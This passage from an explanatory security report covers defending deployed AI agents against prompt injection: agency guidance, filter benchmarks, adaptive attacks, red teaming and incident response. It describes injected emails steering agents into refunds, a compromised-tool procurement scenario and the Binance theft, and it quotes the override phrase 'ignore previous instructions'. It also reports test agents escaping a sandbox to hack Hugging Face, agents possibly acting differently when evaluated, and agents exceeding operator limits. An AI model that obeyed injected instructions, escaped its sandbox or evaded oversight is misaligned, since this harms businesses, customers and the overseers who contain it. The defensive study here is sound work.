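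One objection is that the restriction judges risk by the task, when much of the risk comes from what the agent can access. The agencies' own example of excessive permission is a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings, although arranging meetings sounds harmless. Another objection is that some valuable uses are inherently sensitive. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) assessed that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders, and defending a network usually requires access to sensitive parts of it. A flat ban may also encourage staff to use agents without telling anyone.

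The rest of the guidance is less strict than the headline advice. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took them, and suggests giving an agent more access and autonomy in phases, as evaluations justify it. It also advises classifying each action by its likely impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed. This is more useful than classifying whole tasks. For the retailer, answering a question about opening hours is low risk, a £20 refund is a small financial risk, and changing a customer's bank details is a serious risk. The restriction works best as a starting point, and anyone who wants the agent to do more should have to justify it.

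### A separate identity for each agent

A non-human identity is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want every agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also want organisations to list these identities in a registry, tie each one to an authorised role, regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed.

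This stops an unregistered agent from connecting and lets an organisation switch off one agent without disturbing the others. It may also help investigators tell an agent's actions from an employee's, which most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could not clearly do. Agents that create sub-agents need extra rules. The agencies would forbid an agent to change its own privileges. They would also forbid it to delegate work without approval, unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

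A separate identity offers no protection when an attacker manipulates the real agent. If a forged email leads the agent to issue a refund, the request comes from the right account with the right key, and the log entry looks normal. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation detects tampering with the code but not prompt injection, which leaves the code unchanged.

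The guidance recommends mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides of a connection prove their identity, to ensure "non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny sending a message. This is imprecise, because mutual TLS protects the connection while it lasts but leaves no signed message to show to a third party afterwards. Non-repudiation also requires the agent to sign its requests, and the agencies recommend signed commands elsewhere in the guidance.

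### Short-lived credentials

A thief can steal and misuse an agent's permanent key at any time. The system can instead issue a credential for one task that expires when the task is complete. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which are created only when the agent needs them. For example, the retailer's assistant could receive a token that permits one refund on one order and expires after two minutes.

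A thief who finds an expired token in an old log or a copied file can't use it. But an attacker who still has access to the machine running the agent can wait for the next token, or use the agent to request one. Tokens also have to expire soon enough to limit fast attacks, since an hour is plenty of time for an automated theft.

Organisations tend to overlook some of the access an agent has. According to Mascellino, the NCSC advises them to count four kinds of access towards an agent's "blast radius", the area a failure could damage. An API key lets a program use an online service, an OAuth grant lets one application act in a user's account at another, and an SSH key opens a remote connection to a computer. An authenticated session is a login that is still active, so an agent that controls a browser may be able to use every site where its user is signed in. Replacing the agent's main key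 with a short-lived one does little to protect the user's bank account if the browser stays logged in to it.

### Authorisation at every call

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. In the agencies' support-desk scenario, an attacker compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old "allow" decision to reach account functions that should need a fresh check. Because the organisation hasn't separated its agents properly, the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

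The remedy is a policy decision point, a central service that approves or refuses each request. In the retailer's case it would work like this:

1. The model produces a request to refund £40 on order 1182.
2. The payment service asks the policy decision point whether to accept it.
3. The policy decision point checks that the agent is on the registry and that its role includes refunds.
4. It checks in the order database that the order belongs to the verified customer, that the goods came back unopened and that nobody has already refunded them.
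5. It checks the £50 limit and the total for the day.
6. The payment service pays only if every check succeeds, and records the decision.

Steps 2 to 6 do not depend on the text of the email. The checks also deal with the confused deputy problem if they cover both the agent and the person making the request. In the firewall scenario, the agent had permission to delete logs but the person asking did not, so checking both would have blocked the request.

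Per-call authorisation fails when the policy permits the harmful action. For example, a customer who returns an empty box can get a refund if the warehouse records the goods as unopened. The policy decision point also becomes a valuable target, and when it fails, the organisation must either stop work or skip the check. The agencies favour stopping, and advise that agents should by default halt and refer uncertain cases to a person.

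Dividing the work between agents makes the policy easier to write. The agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The retailer could have one agent, with no access to tools, read emails and pass on only an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. A second agent, which never sees the email, could then request the refund. An attacker may still get the first agent to pass on a false order number, but a field that accepts only digits cannot carry a new instruction.

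### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files, programs and connections that its operator has allowed. Sandboxes matter most for agents that write and run code, because nobody can list in advance everything such code might do. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes and, where possible, keeping the environment where the agent acts, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model separate from one another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that an isolated agent should have no write access to logs, so that it cannot erase evidence of what it did.

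If an agent opens an infected file in a sandbox, the malware should be unable to infect anything else. But a sandbox doesn't restrict tools that are designed to act outside it, so an assistant with a refund tool can still send a bad refund request even if its sandbox is perfect.

Sandboxes can also have flaws, and the NCSC warns that agents may find them. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), from an accountants' professional body, describes a July incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on its GPT 5.6 Sol model. The agents escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The incident shows that an operator shouldn't treat a sandbox as unbreakable when a very capable model is inside it. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that the test did not reflect normal deployment, where model safeguards and restrictions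 are in place. The incident therefore doesn't indicate how often an ordinary business agent would try to escape.

Network limits restrict which outside addresses an agent can contact. The NCSC advises blocking all connections by default where possible, then allowing the necessary ones using an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) or a "service-aware" proxy. This kind of proxy stands between the agent and a service and can distinguish between operations, so it might let an agent download from a code-sharing site but not upload to it.

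An agent that can contact only approved servers cannot fetch malware from an attacker's server or send customers' data there, even if it receives a phishing email. This limit fails when the attacker can use a permitted route. For example, a retailer's assistant that has to send emails could put another customer's address in a reply without contacting a forbidden server. The list of approved servers also gets longer as staff add exceptions and forget to remove them.

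A later edition of ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* discusses a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, on an incident during a test of AI agents. The agents' unrestricted access to the open internet contributed to the incident. ICAEW lists restricting this access as part of configuring agents properly.

### Reversible actions

A mistake does less harm if the action can be undone. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return a system to a known good state, and they put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature. The retailer might hold each refund for 24 hours before paying it, or have the assistant archive old customer records instead of deleting them.

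Reversing an action depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. A 24-hour delay on refunds is little help if staff check them once a week. Some actions cannot be reversed. For example, the retailer cannot recall a confidential document after the assistant has emailed it to a stranger. Such actions need a check beforehand, usually by a person.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend human approval where an error would have serious consequences, for example before an agent resets a system, deletes critical records or sends data out of the network. System designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker who controlled its behaviour could have it classify a fraudulent payment as routine.

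Human approval can stop a harmful action that every automatic rule permits, because an employee may know that a supplier closed last month or that a request is out of character. It fails when the employee doesn't check the request carefully. People who see a long run of harmless requests tend to start approving them without reading, which is called approval fatigue.

The joint guidance relies heavily on human approval but includes no measurements of approval fatigue. It acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them and that their logs are often long and repetitive. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports a similar British warning about speed and the rule that an agent is not ready for use if its operators cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. ICAEW, however, reports that the AI Security Institute credited human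 review and good security practice with limiting the damage in its test case. That is encouraging, but people testing AI agents have more reason to be alert than a clerk who approves refunds all day.

Suppose an employee of the retailer reviews 200 refunds a day, spending one minute on each, and one refund in 5,000 is fraudulent. The reviews would take three hours and 20 minutes a day, and the employee would see a fraudulent refund about once every 25 working days. An employee who approved every refund without reading it would be right 99.98% of the time, so the approval records would look excellent.

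The retailer can find out whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting harmless fake requests and counting how many they catch. It can also ask for fewer approvals, perhaps by raising the threshold from £50 to £200, although this lets larger frauds through automatically. The approval screen should show the order, amount and account taken directly from the company's databases, because the attacker's email may influence a summary written by the assistant as well as the request.

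The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. Several agents can catch an error that one agent makes at random. But if they all use the same model and read the same malicious email, they may well make the same mistake, so their approval provides less assurance than the same number of independent approvals would. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus between agents.

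### The procurement agent with broad and with scoped access

The agencies' procurement scenario shows how these measures work together. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, and the logs attribute these actions to the trusted agent.

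The agencies leave the scenario there. Applying their recommendations to the same attack gives a different result:

| What the attacker tries | With broad access | With scoped access |
|---|---|---|
| Take the agent's credentials through the tool | The tool shares the agent's access | The tool runs in its own sandbox and never receives the agent's keys |
| Change a contract | The agent can edit any contract | The agent can read only the contract for the current order |
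| Pay a false invoice | The agent can approve any payment | The payment service accepts only invoices that match an order, up to £1,000 each and £5,000 a day |
| Send the money to a new account | The agent can change suppliers' details | An employee confirms every change by calling the supplier on a known number |
| Get other agents to help | They trust whatever the procurement agent sends | Each service checks every request for itself |
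| Avoid discovery | Logs show only normal actions by a trusted agent | Separate logs record which tool supplied the data behind each request |

The limits in the right-hand column are invented, but they make it possible to calculate the loss. With broad access, the attacker can take whatever the organisation's accounts and credit allow. With scoped access, the attacker needs a matching order and control of a registered supplier's account. Even then, the attacker can take at most £5,000 a day without an employee's approval, or £25,000 between checks if the finance team checks payments every five working days.

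The attacker can still use the compromised tool to read whatever the agent sends it, perhaps including prices, and to return false data that leads the agent to recommend a bad supplier. A convincing invoice above £1,000 may also get past a tired employee. The protection takes staff time, and the organisation has to keep its rules and limits up to date. This is the "friction" that it originally wanted to avoid, so permissions often grow again unless somebody reviews them.

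### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's own AI tools on the way in. Binance published its account on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the sequence:

- In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and colleagues did.
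- In September, the attackers invited a second engineer to interviews for a fictitious job and got them to download a "test assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malware that the computer's security software missed.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to access an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the machines of the first engineer and a third one. On the first engineer's machine they found a token that permitted its holder to deploy containers, which are packaged programs, on Binance's systems.
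- On 29 October, they logged in to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a malicious script. Large transfers left five of Binance's wallets within four minutes.

Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that anyone stole the wallets' private keys. The attackers apparently didn't need the keys, because they could submit withdrawals through a service already authorised to make them. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, this time in conventional software.

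The AI tool's role is the least clear part of the attack. Muncaster does not explain what the tool was for, what access it had or how the attackers abused it. They may have used prompt injection, or simply used the tool as the second engineer could. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it was dissatisfied with the old controls, but companies often rebuild compromised systems as a precaution. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens with the attackers using the AI tool to take control of the wallets, which leaves out important steps. By the article's own timeline, the tool led the attackers to two developers' systems, and they reached the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

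In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, says the victim's own AI tool was the only new element in the attack. Segal says of the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, that "none of it required a model". Segal had no inside information about the case, but the published sequence of events supports this reading.

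Several of the measures above apply to the theft, although nobody can know whether they would have prevented it. Segal recommends running unvetted code in a disposable virtual machine, a kind of sandbox, which would have kept the test assignment away from the work computer. A deployment token that expired within minutes would have been useless nine days later, but attackers who still controlled the engineer's machine could have taken a new one. Requiring a second person to approve any new container near the wallets might have been a stronger barrier. Reversal helped only in part. Constantin reports that about $2.85 billion, some 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

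Other organisations can check for the same weakness without knowing exactly what happened to Binance's tool. For each internal AI tool, they can work out what someone with one employee's laptop could make it do and which other machines that person could reach through it.

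## Filtering inputs and outputs, and testing by attack

Restricting permissions limits the damage a successful attack can do to the retailer, and filters can make attacks less likely to succeed. A filter is a program or model that screens text entering or leaving an AI system and blocks some of it. Vendors often sell filters as "guardrails". An organisation can test how well its filters and permission limits work together by arranging an authorised attack on its own system, which security teams call red teaming.

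### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest filters are rules in ordinary code. One of the retailer's rules could reject emails containing invisible text, and another could block replies containing a card number or a link to an unapproved site. Rules add almost no delay, and staff can read them to see why they blocked a message. They suit content with a fixed form, but prompt injection has no fixed form. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC article by David C, warns against relying on filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

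A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and normal text. It gives each new text a score, often between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the text if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Classifiers can recognise wordings that were not in the examples. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more normal messages.

A second language model can also act as a judge. The software gives it the user's request and the text to check, and prompts it to decide whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The judge can therefore use context, such as that "refund order 1182" is normal in a customer's email but suspicious in a product review. The result depends heavily on how the developer words the prompt. In Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the same judge caught 11% of injections with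 one wording and 93% with another, but the second wording also increased the share of normal texts it flagged from 1.4% to 18.9%. An attacker can also aim an injection at the judge, since it is a language model too.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend combining these methods, and placing controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. They say that checks on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. In the retailer's assistant, filters could sit in four places:

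| Position | What a filter might stop | What a false alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Hidden instructions to pay a refund | A customer gets no answer |
| Documents and tool results, before the model reads them | Instructions planted in a product review | The assistant lacks information and cannot finish the task |
| Tool request, before it runs | A refund unrelated to the customer's question | A genuine refund has to wait |
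| Reply, before it goes out | Another customer's address | A harmless reply goes to an employee for checking |

### Delay and false alarms

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a small classifier takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than language-model judges on the same hardware. A judge would therefore need about 20 seconds there, although operators normally run such models on much faster chips. The judges did score better on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. For a filter with several stages, *Gate AI* (2026) reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds and a mean of 104, but the slowest 5% of texts take at least 571. At the mean delay, screening ten tool results adds about a second to an agent's task. That hardly matters when answering emails, but it might in a phone conversation.

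False alarms are usually the bigger problem because attacks are rare. Suppose the retailer receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks. Its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests.

- Real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 99 ÷ 10,098, or about 1%

Staff who spent a minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to find the 99 attacks. If the software blocked everything the filter flagged, almost 10,000 honest customers would get no answer. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would spare about 9,000 of them, while raising the detection rate to 100% would catch only one more attack.

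False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads ten tool results and the filter has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it interrupts nearly 10% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

One way to reduce these drawbacks is to check every exchange with a simple filter and use a stronger one only on what the first flags. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a system for stopping jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to make a model break its own safety rules. The first stage reads numbers the model already computes while producing an answer, so it needs almost no extra computation. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because flagged exchanges go to a stronger classifier instead of being refused immediately. The company's previous system increased computation by 23.7%, while the new one increases it by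 about 1%. During a month of real traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 per million.

The retailer cannot read the internal numbers of a rented model, but it could get a similar effect by sending whatever a small classifier flags to a judge. It should also log what the filters block, so that staff can find attacks and anything blocked by mistake.

### Why published scores mislead buyers

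A filter's score on a public test is a poor guide to how it will perform inside a particular agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 injection filters and two judges on AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without any attack, so any alarm on the results was false.

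The filters' false alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One popular filter, PIGuard, gave its maximum attack score to a message that only confirmed a password change. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks. A filter's false alarm rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on the agent tests, but filters that raised many false alarms on one agent test generally raised many on the other.

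Detection rates varied even more between tests. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples. The best filter on both agent tests, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of injections in one and 100% in the other, with almost no false alarms. Liu found no attacks from either test in its training data, but the data did include instructions planted in documents and tool results.

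To choose a filter, the retailer can run each candidate on a few thousand of its own past emails and order records and count how many tasks the filter would have stopped. It can then plant test attacks in the same material. Even the better filters in Liu's study missed most injections that asked for a harmless but unrelated task. The study also fixed all its attacks in advance, so its detection rates are upper limits for an attacker who knows the filter.

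### When attackers adapt

A fixed list of attacks doesn't show how a defence holds up against attackers who change their approach after each failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. For one model specially trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

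Unlike a fraudster emailing the retailer, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and their automated attack on the filters received the filter's score after each attempt. The results therefore show that the defences can be broken, but not how often a fraudster's email would succeed. The retailer can withhold some of these advantages by not telling senders why it blocked a message and by limiting how many emails each customer can send. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

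Repeated attempts help even an attacker with little skill, as the earlier calculation with 500 malicious emails showed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p = 0.01 and n = 100, this probability is about 63%.

Actual attack success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The gap is probably because some cases are much harder than others, and repeated attempts on those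 keep failing. An average success rate can therefore hide a few tasks that are very easy to attack.

Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note that attacks collected in a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used a group of cooperating AI agents to attack seven models in 100 scenarios. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after the full 320. Three leading models with downloadable weights resisted them in only 1%.

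The test measured the models alone, with outside filters switched off. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the task, so a model might refuse plainly harmful ones more often. The attacker's ability also made a large difference. Weaker Gemini models never broke Argon within 150 attempts, but another copy of Argon broke it in 13% of scenarios. A good result may not last once attackers have better models.

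### Can prompt injection be fixed?

The NCSC argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed because language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. David C warns that companies, which are now building language models into most kinds of software, may face a wave of break-ins like the one caused by SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of break-ins to make safer methods normal.

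The article advises designers to assume that an attacker who can confuse the model can use every tool the model can. It favours safeguards in ordinary code and passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While reading a customer's email, the retailer's assistant would have only that customer's rights.

Researchers who build defences into a system's design accept that the model can still be confused, but argue that the system around it can be secure. One such design, CaMeL, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text away from the part that plans the task, and an ordinary program carries out the plan. The program labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before every tool call. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under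 attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection of the kind it covers succeeded. It processed almost three times as much text.

Another design, Progent, checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and values. Its developers report that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Most such results come from fixed attacks, which also made the earlier defences look strong, so Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack written against it. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since they tried one handwritten attack on a small model, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on the same approach. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

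The evidence is firmer for the narrower task of stopping a model from revealing secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's answers let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But code that looks for a known secret is much easier to write than code that recognises every harmful instruction.

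Defences by design also leave gaps. The retailer's assistant has to act on customers' emails, so an email can still influence whether it pays a refund. Asking an employee to approve each case brings back approval fatigue. These designs control an assistant's actions but not the text it writes, so a planted document can still produce a misleading summary. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two indirect ways information can leak.

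The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since David C points readers to CaMeL. Nobody knows how to make a language model immune to injected instructions, but a system's designer can make some of the consequences impossible. The article advises caution when a vendor claims its product can "stop" prompt injection. A buyer can ask which actions the product makes impossible and which it only makes less likely.

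### Red teaming step by step

A red-team exercise starts with its scope: which version of the system the testers will attack, what they may access, what they know and when they must stop. The retailer should give the testers a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money. The retailer should also tell them which defences it uses, because a defence that depends on secrecy may not work for long.

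The team then turns its threat model into a list of goals, each with a clear test of success, such as "the assistant requests a refund on an order that doesn't belong to the sender". Dziemian, Lin and colleagues did this on a large scale in a public contest supported by AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Each of the 41 scenarios specified a normal task, a place where an attacker could plausibly put text, and a harmful action. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt.

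Testers change their approach after each failed attack and record everything. They also repeat promising attacks, because the same text can produce different behaviour each time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also suggest varying the agent's tools, access and autonomy.

Scoring needs more than a count of successful attacks. In the contest, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model usually checked whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. The retailer could record the result at each layer. Suppose that, of 400 malicious emails, 60 pass the filter, nine lead the model to request a refund, and the payment service pays none. In those nine cases, the filter and the model both failed, and only the payment checks prevented a loss. People should review a sample of the scores, because judge models make mistakes.

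Repairs should address the cause. If someone uses an email to get a refund on another person's order, a filter rule against the email's wording will stop little more than that email. Having the payment service check who owns the order will stop every attack of this type.

The team then retests with the original attack, new variations, and ordinary requests to check that the repair doesn't block honest customers. The team should keep some attacks hidden from the developers until this retest. Otherwise they may unintentionally fit the repair to the test, as happens when developers train a filter on a benchmark.

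### What a pass shows

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The retailer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided the attempts were independent and resembled those a real attacker would make. But at a rate just below 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

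Testers can only try attacks they think of. In the contest, the number of successful attacks kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A pass shows only that one group of testers, with the time and knowledge they had, failed to break one version of the system.

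Participants in the contest could read the conversation before their attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for this type of attack, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

### Expert and automated testers

In 2025, human testers still outperformed automated attacks. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, human testers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%. Automated testing has since improved greatly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find injections by having it compete against models learning to resist them. In scenarios from an earlier contest, it found more successful attacks than human testers did. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, but the researchers still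 call robustness "far from solved".

Automated testers can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them after every change. They work towards goals that people have set and scored, usually through a chosen entry point. In OpenAI's training, for example, the attacker could alter only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files. An expert can question the goals. Someone who knows the retail business might notice that a customer can get a blocked refund released by phoning an employee. The retailer can use automated attacks for coverage and spend its experts' time on the routes the automated tests leave out.

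### How often to repeat the tests

Official guidance sets no fixed interval for testing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask for "regular" security assessments, including red-team exercises, and continuous evaluation of what agents can do throughout their development. The SANS Institute's self-assessment, *How mature is your AI security posture?*, gives high marks for automated attacks in the software release process and the highest for continuous testing. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their contest quarterly because fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly.

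For the retailer, it is better to test mainly when the assistant changes than on a fixed schedule. It could run its automated attacks whenever somebody changes the model, the instructions, a tool or a data source, and bring in experts before launch and before any major extension of what the assistant can do. It also needs some scheduled tests, because attackers improve even when the assistant stays the same.

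## Monitoring and incident response

Even a well-tested assistant may do something in use that its tests didn't cover. The retailer therefore needs to record what its assistant does, and to decide in advance who can stop it and how. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, advised federal agencies on their logs in August 2026. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA wants agencies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack.

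### What to log

To reconstruct what an AI system did, an investigator needs the prompts it received, the text it retrieved, and the tool calls it made with their results. The logs should also show the identity behind each action, meaning both the agent's account and the person it was working for. Different programs write these entries, so they end up in several logs, and a trace number links them. The retailer's mail server could give every incoming email a unique number, which every other program would copy into whatever it logs about that email. For a £40 refund, the entries might be:

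| Log | Identity | Entry under trace number 7F31 |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Customer | Email received, with its full text |
| Document search | Assistant | Returns policy, version 12, passages 3 and 4 |
| Model | Assistant | Full prompt, model version, and output requesting a refund |
| Policy decision point | Assistant, for the customer | Refund of £40 on order 1182 allowed, with the result of each check |
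| Payment service | Assistant | £40 paid |
| Mail server | Assistant | Reply sent, with its recipient and full text |

Without the trace number, an investigator would have to match entries by time, which is slow and unreliable when the assistant handles dozens of emails at once.

Logs must preserve the text as the model received it, because someone may have edited the source since. Rerunning the prompt is a poor substitute, since the model may answer differently. The model's explanation of an action is also weak evidence, because it is generated text and may be wrong.

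After an incident, organisations cannot create the records they need to investigate it. A talk prepared for a NIST workshop in May listed prompt logs, baselines for model drift and patterns of access to embeddings among the data to set up beforehand (NIST, 2026).

### Storage and privacy

Text takes up little space. If the assistant handles 2,000 emails a day and calls the model five times for each, with 40 kilobytes of text per call, full logs would grow by 400 megabytes a day, or 146 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of 2p per gigabyte per month, storing a year of logs would cost about £3 a month. Services that make logs searchable usually charge far more, and a coding agent that works for hours produces much more text. The retailer can save space by logging only the version numbers of its standing instructions and policies, provided it keeps the old versions.

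Privacy is the bigger problem. The logs contain a second copy of customers' emails, addresses and orders, and perhaps details the retailer never asked for, such as a medical reason for a return. Anyone who broke into the logs could steal all of this. Data protection law in Britain and the EU also forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text for six months in a store that few employees can open, and after that to keep only times, identities, tool names and trace numbers. Deleting the text after 30 days would protect customers better, but the evidence might be gone before anyone noticed an incident.

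### Comparing behaviour with a baseline

A baseline is a description of an agent's normal behaviour, and monitoring software raises an alert when the agent departs from it. The retailer could build one by counting over a few weeks, for example, how many customer records the assistant opens per email. If the assistant opens five records or fewer for 99.9% of emails, an alert at six would go off for about two of the 2,000 emails a day, even when nothing is wrong. The retailer has to measure again whenever the assistant gets a new model or tool, and the numbers may also shift in the weeks before Christmas.

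Some rules can be based on the agent's approved purpose and need no statistics. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, suggests checking storage and database logs for writing or copying that doesn't fit an agent's documented function. The retailer's assistant rarely needs to email anyone except the customer whose case it is handling, so a single message to another address justifies an alert.

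These comparisons matter because each log entry still looks legitimate when an attacker manipulates the genuine agent. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises organisations to work out in advance where "normal" behaviour could hide a compromise. If the retailer's assistant opens a customer's record, an investigator can follow the trace number back to the incoming email and check whether it asked for anything that required the record.

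### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents involving AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say only that they "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) singles out models that are not yet in use and models with reduced safeguards.

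The document deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. A control incident is also a cyber security incident if its target is a computer system or information. For example, an agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. The agencies treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so they would not class them as control incidents.

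The announcement by the NSA (2026) is looser. It describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, which would seem to include prompt injection. It also urges every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices, a much wider audience than the document's own. For an ordinary user like the retailer, the practices could translate as follows:

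| Stage | Practices | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limit the assistant's access, write a shutdown policy and rehearse it |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Set up alerts, and trigger one on purpose every month |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Stopping undesired activity | Copy the logs and revoke the assistant's credentials |
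| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart | Repair the cause and repeat the attack on a test copy |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | Tell customers, the data protection regulator and the model's supplier |

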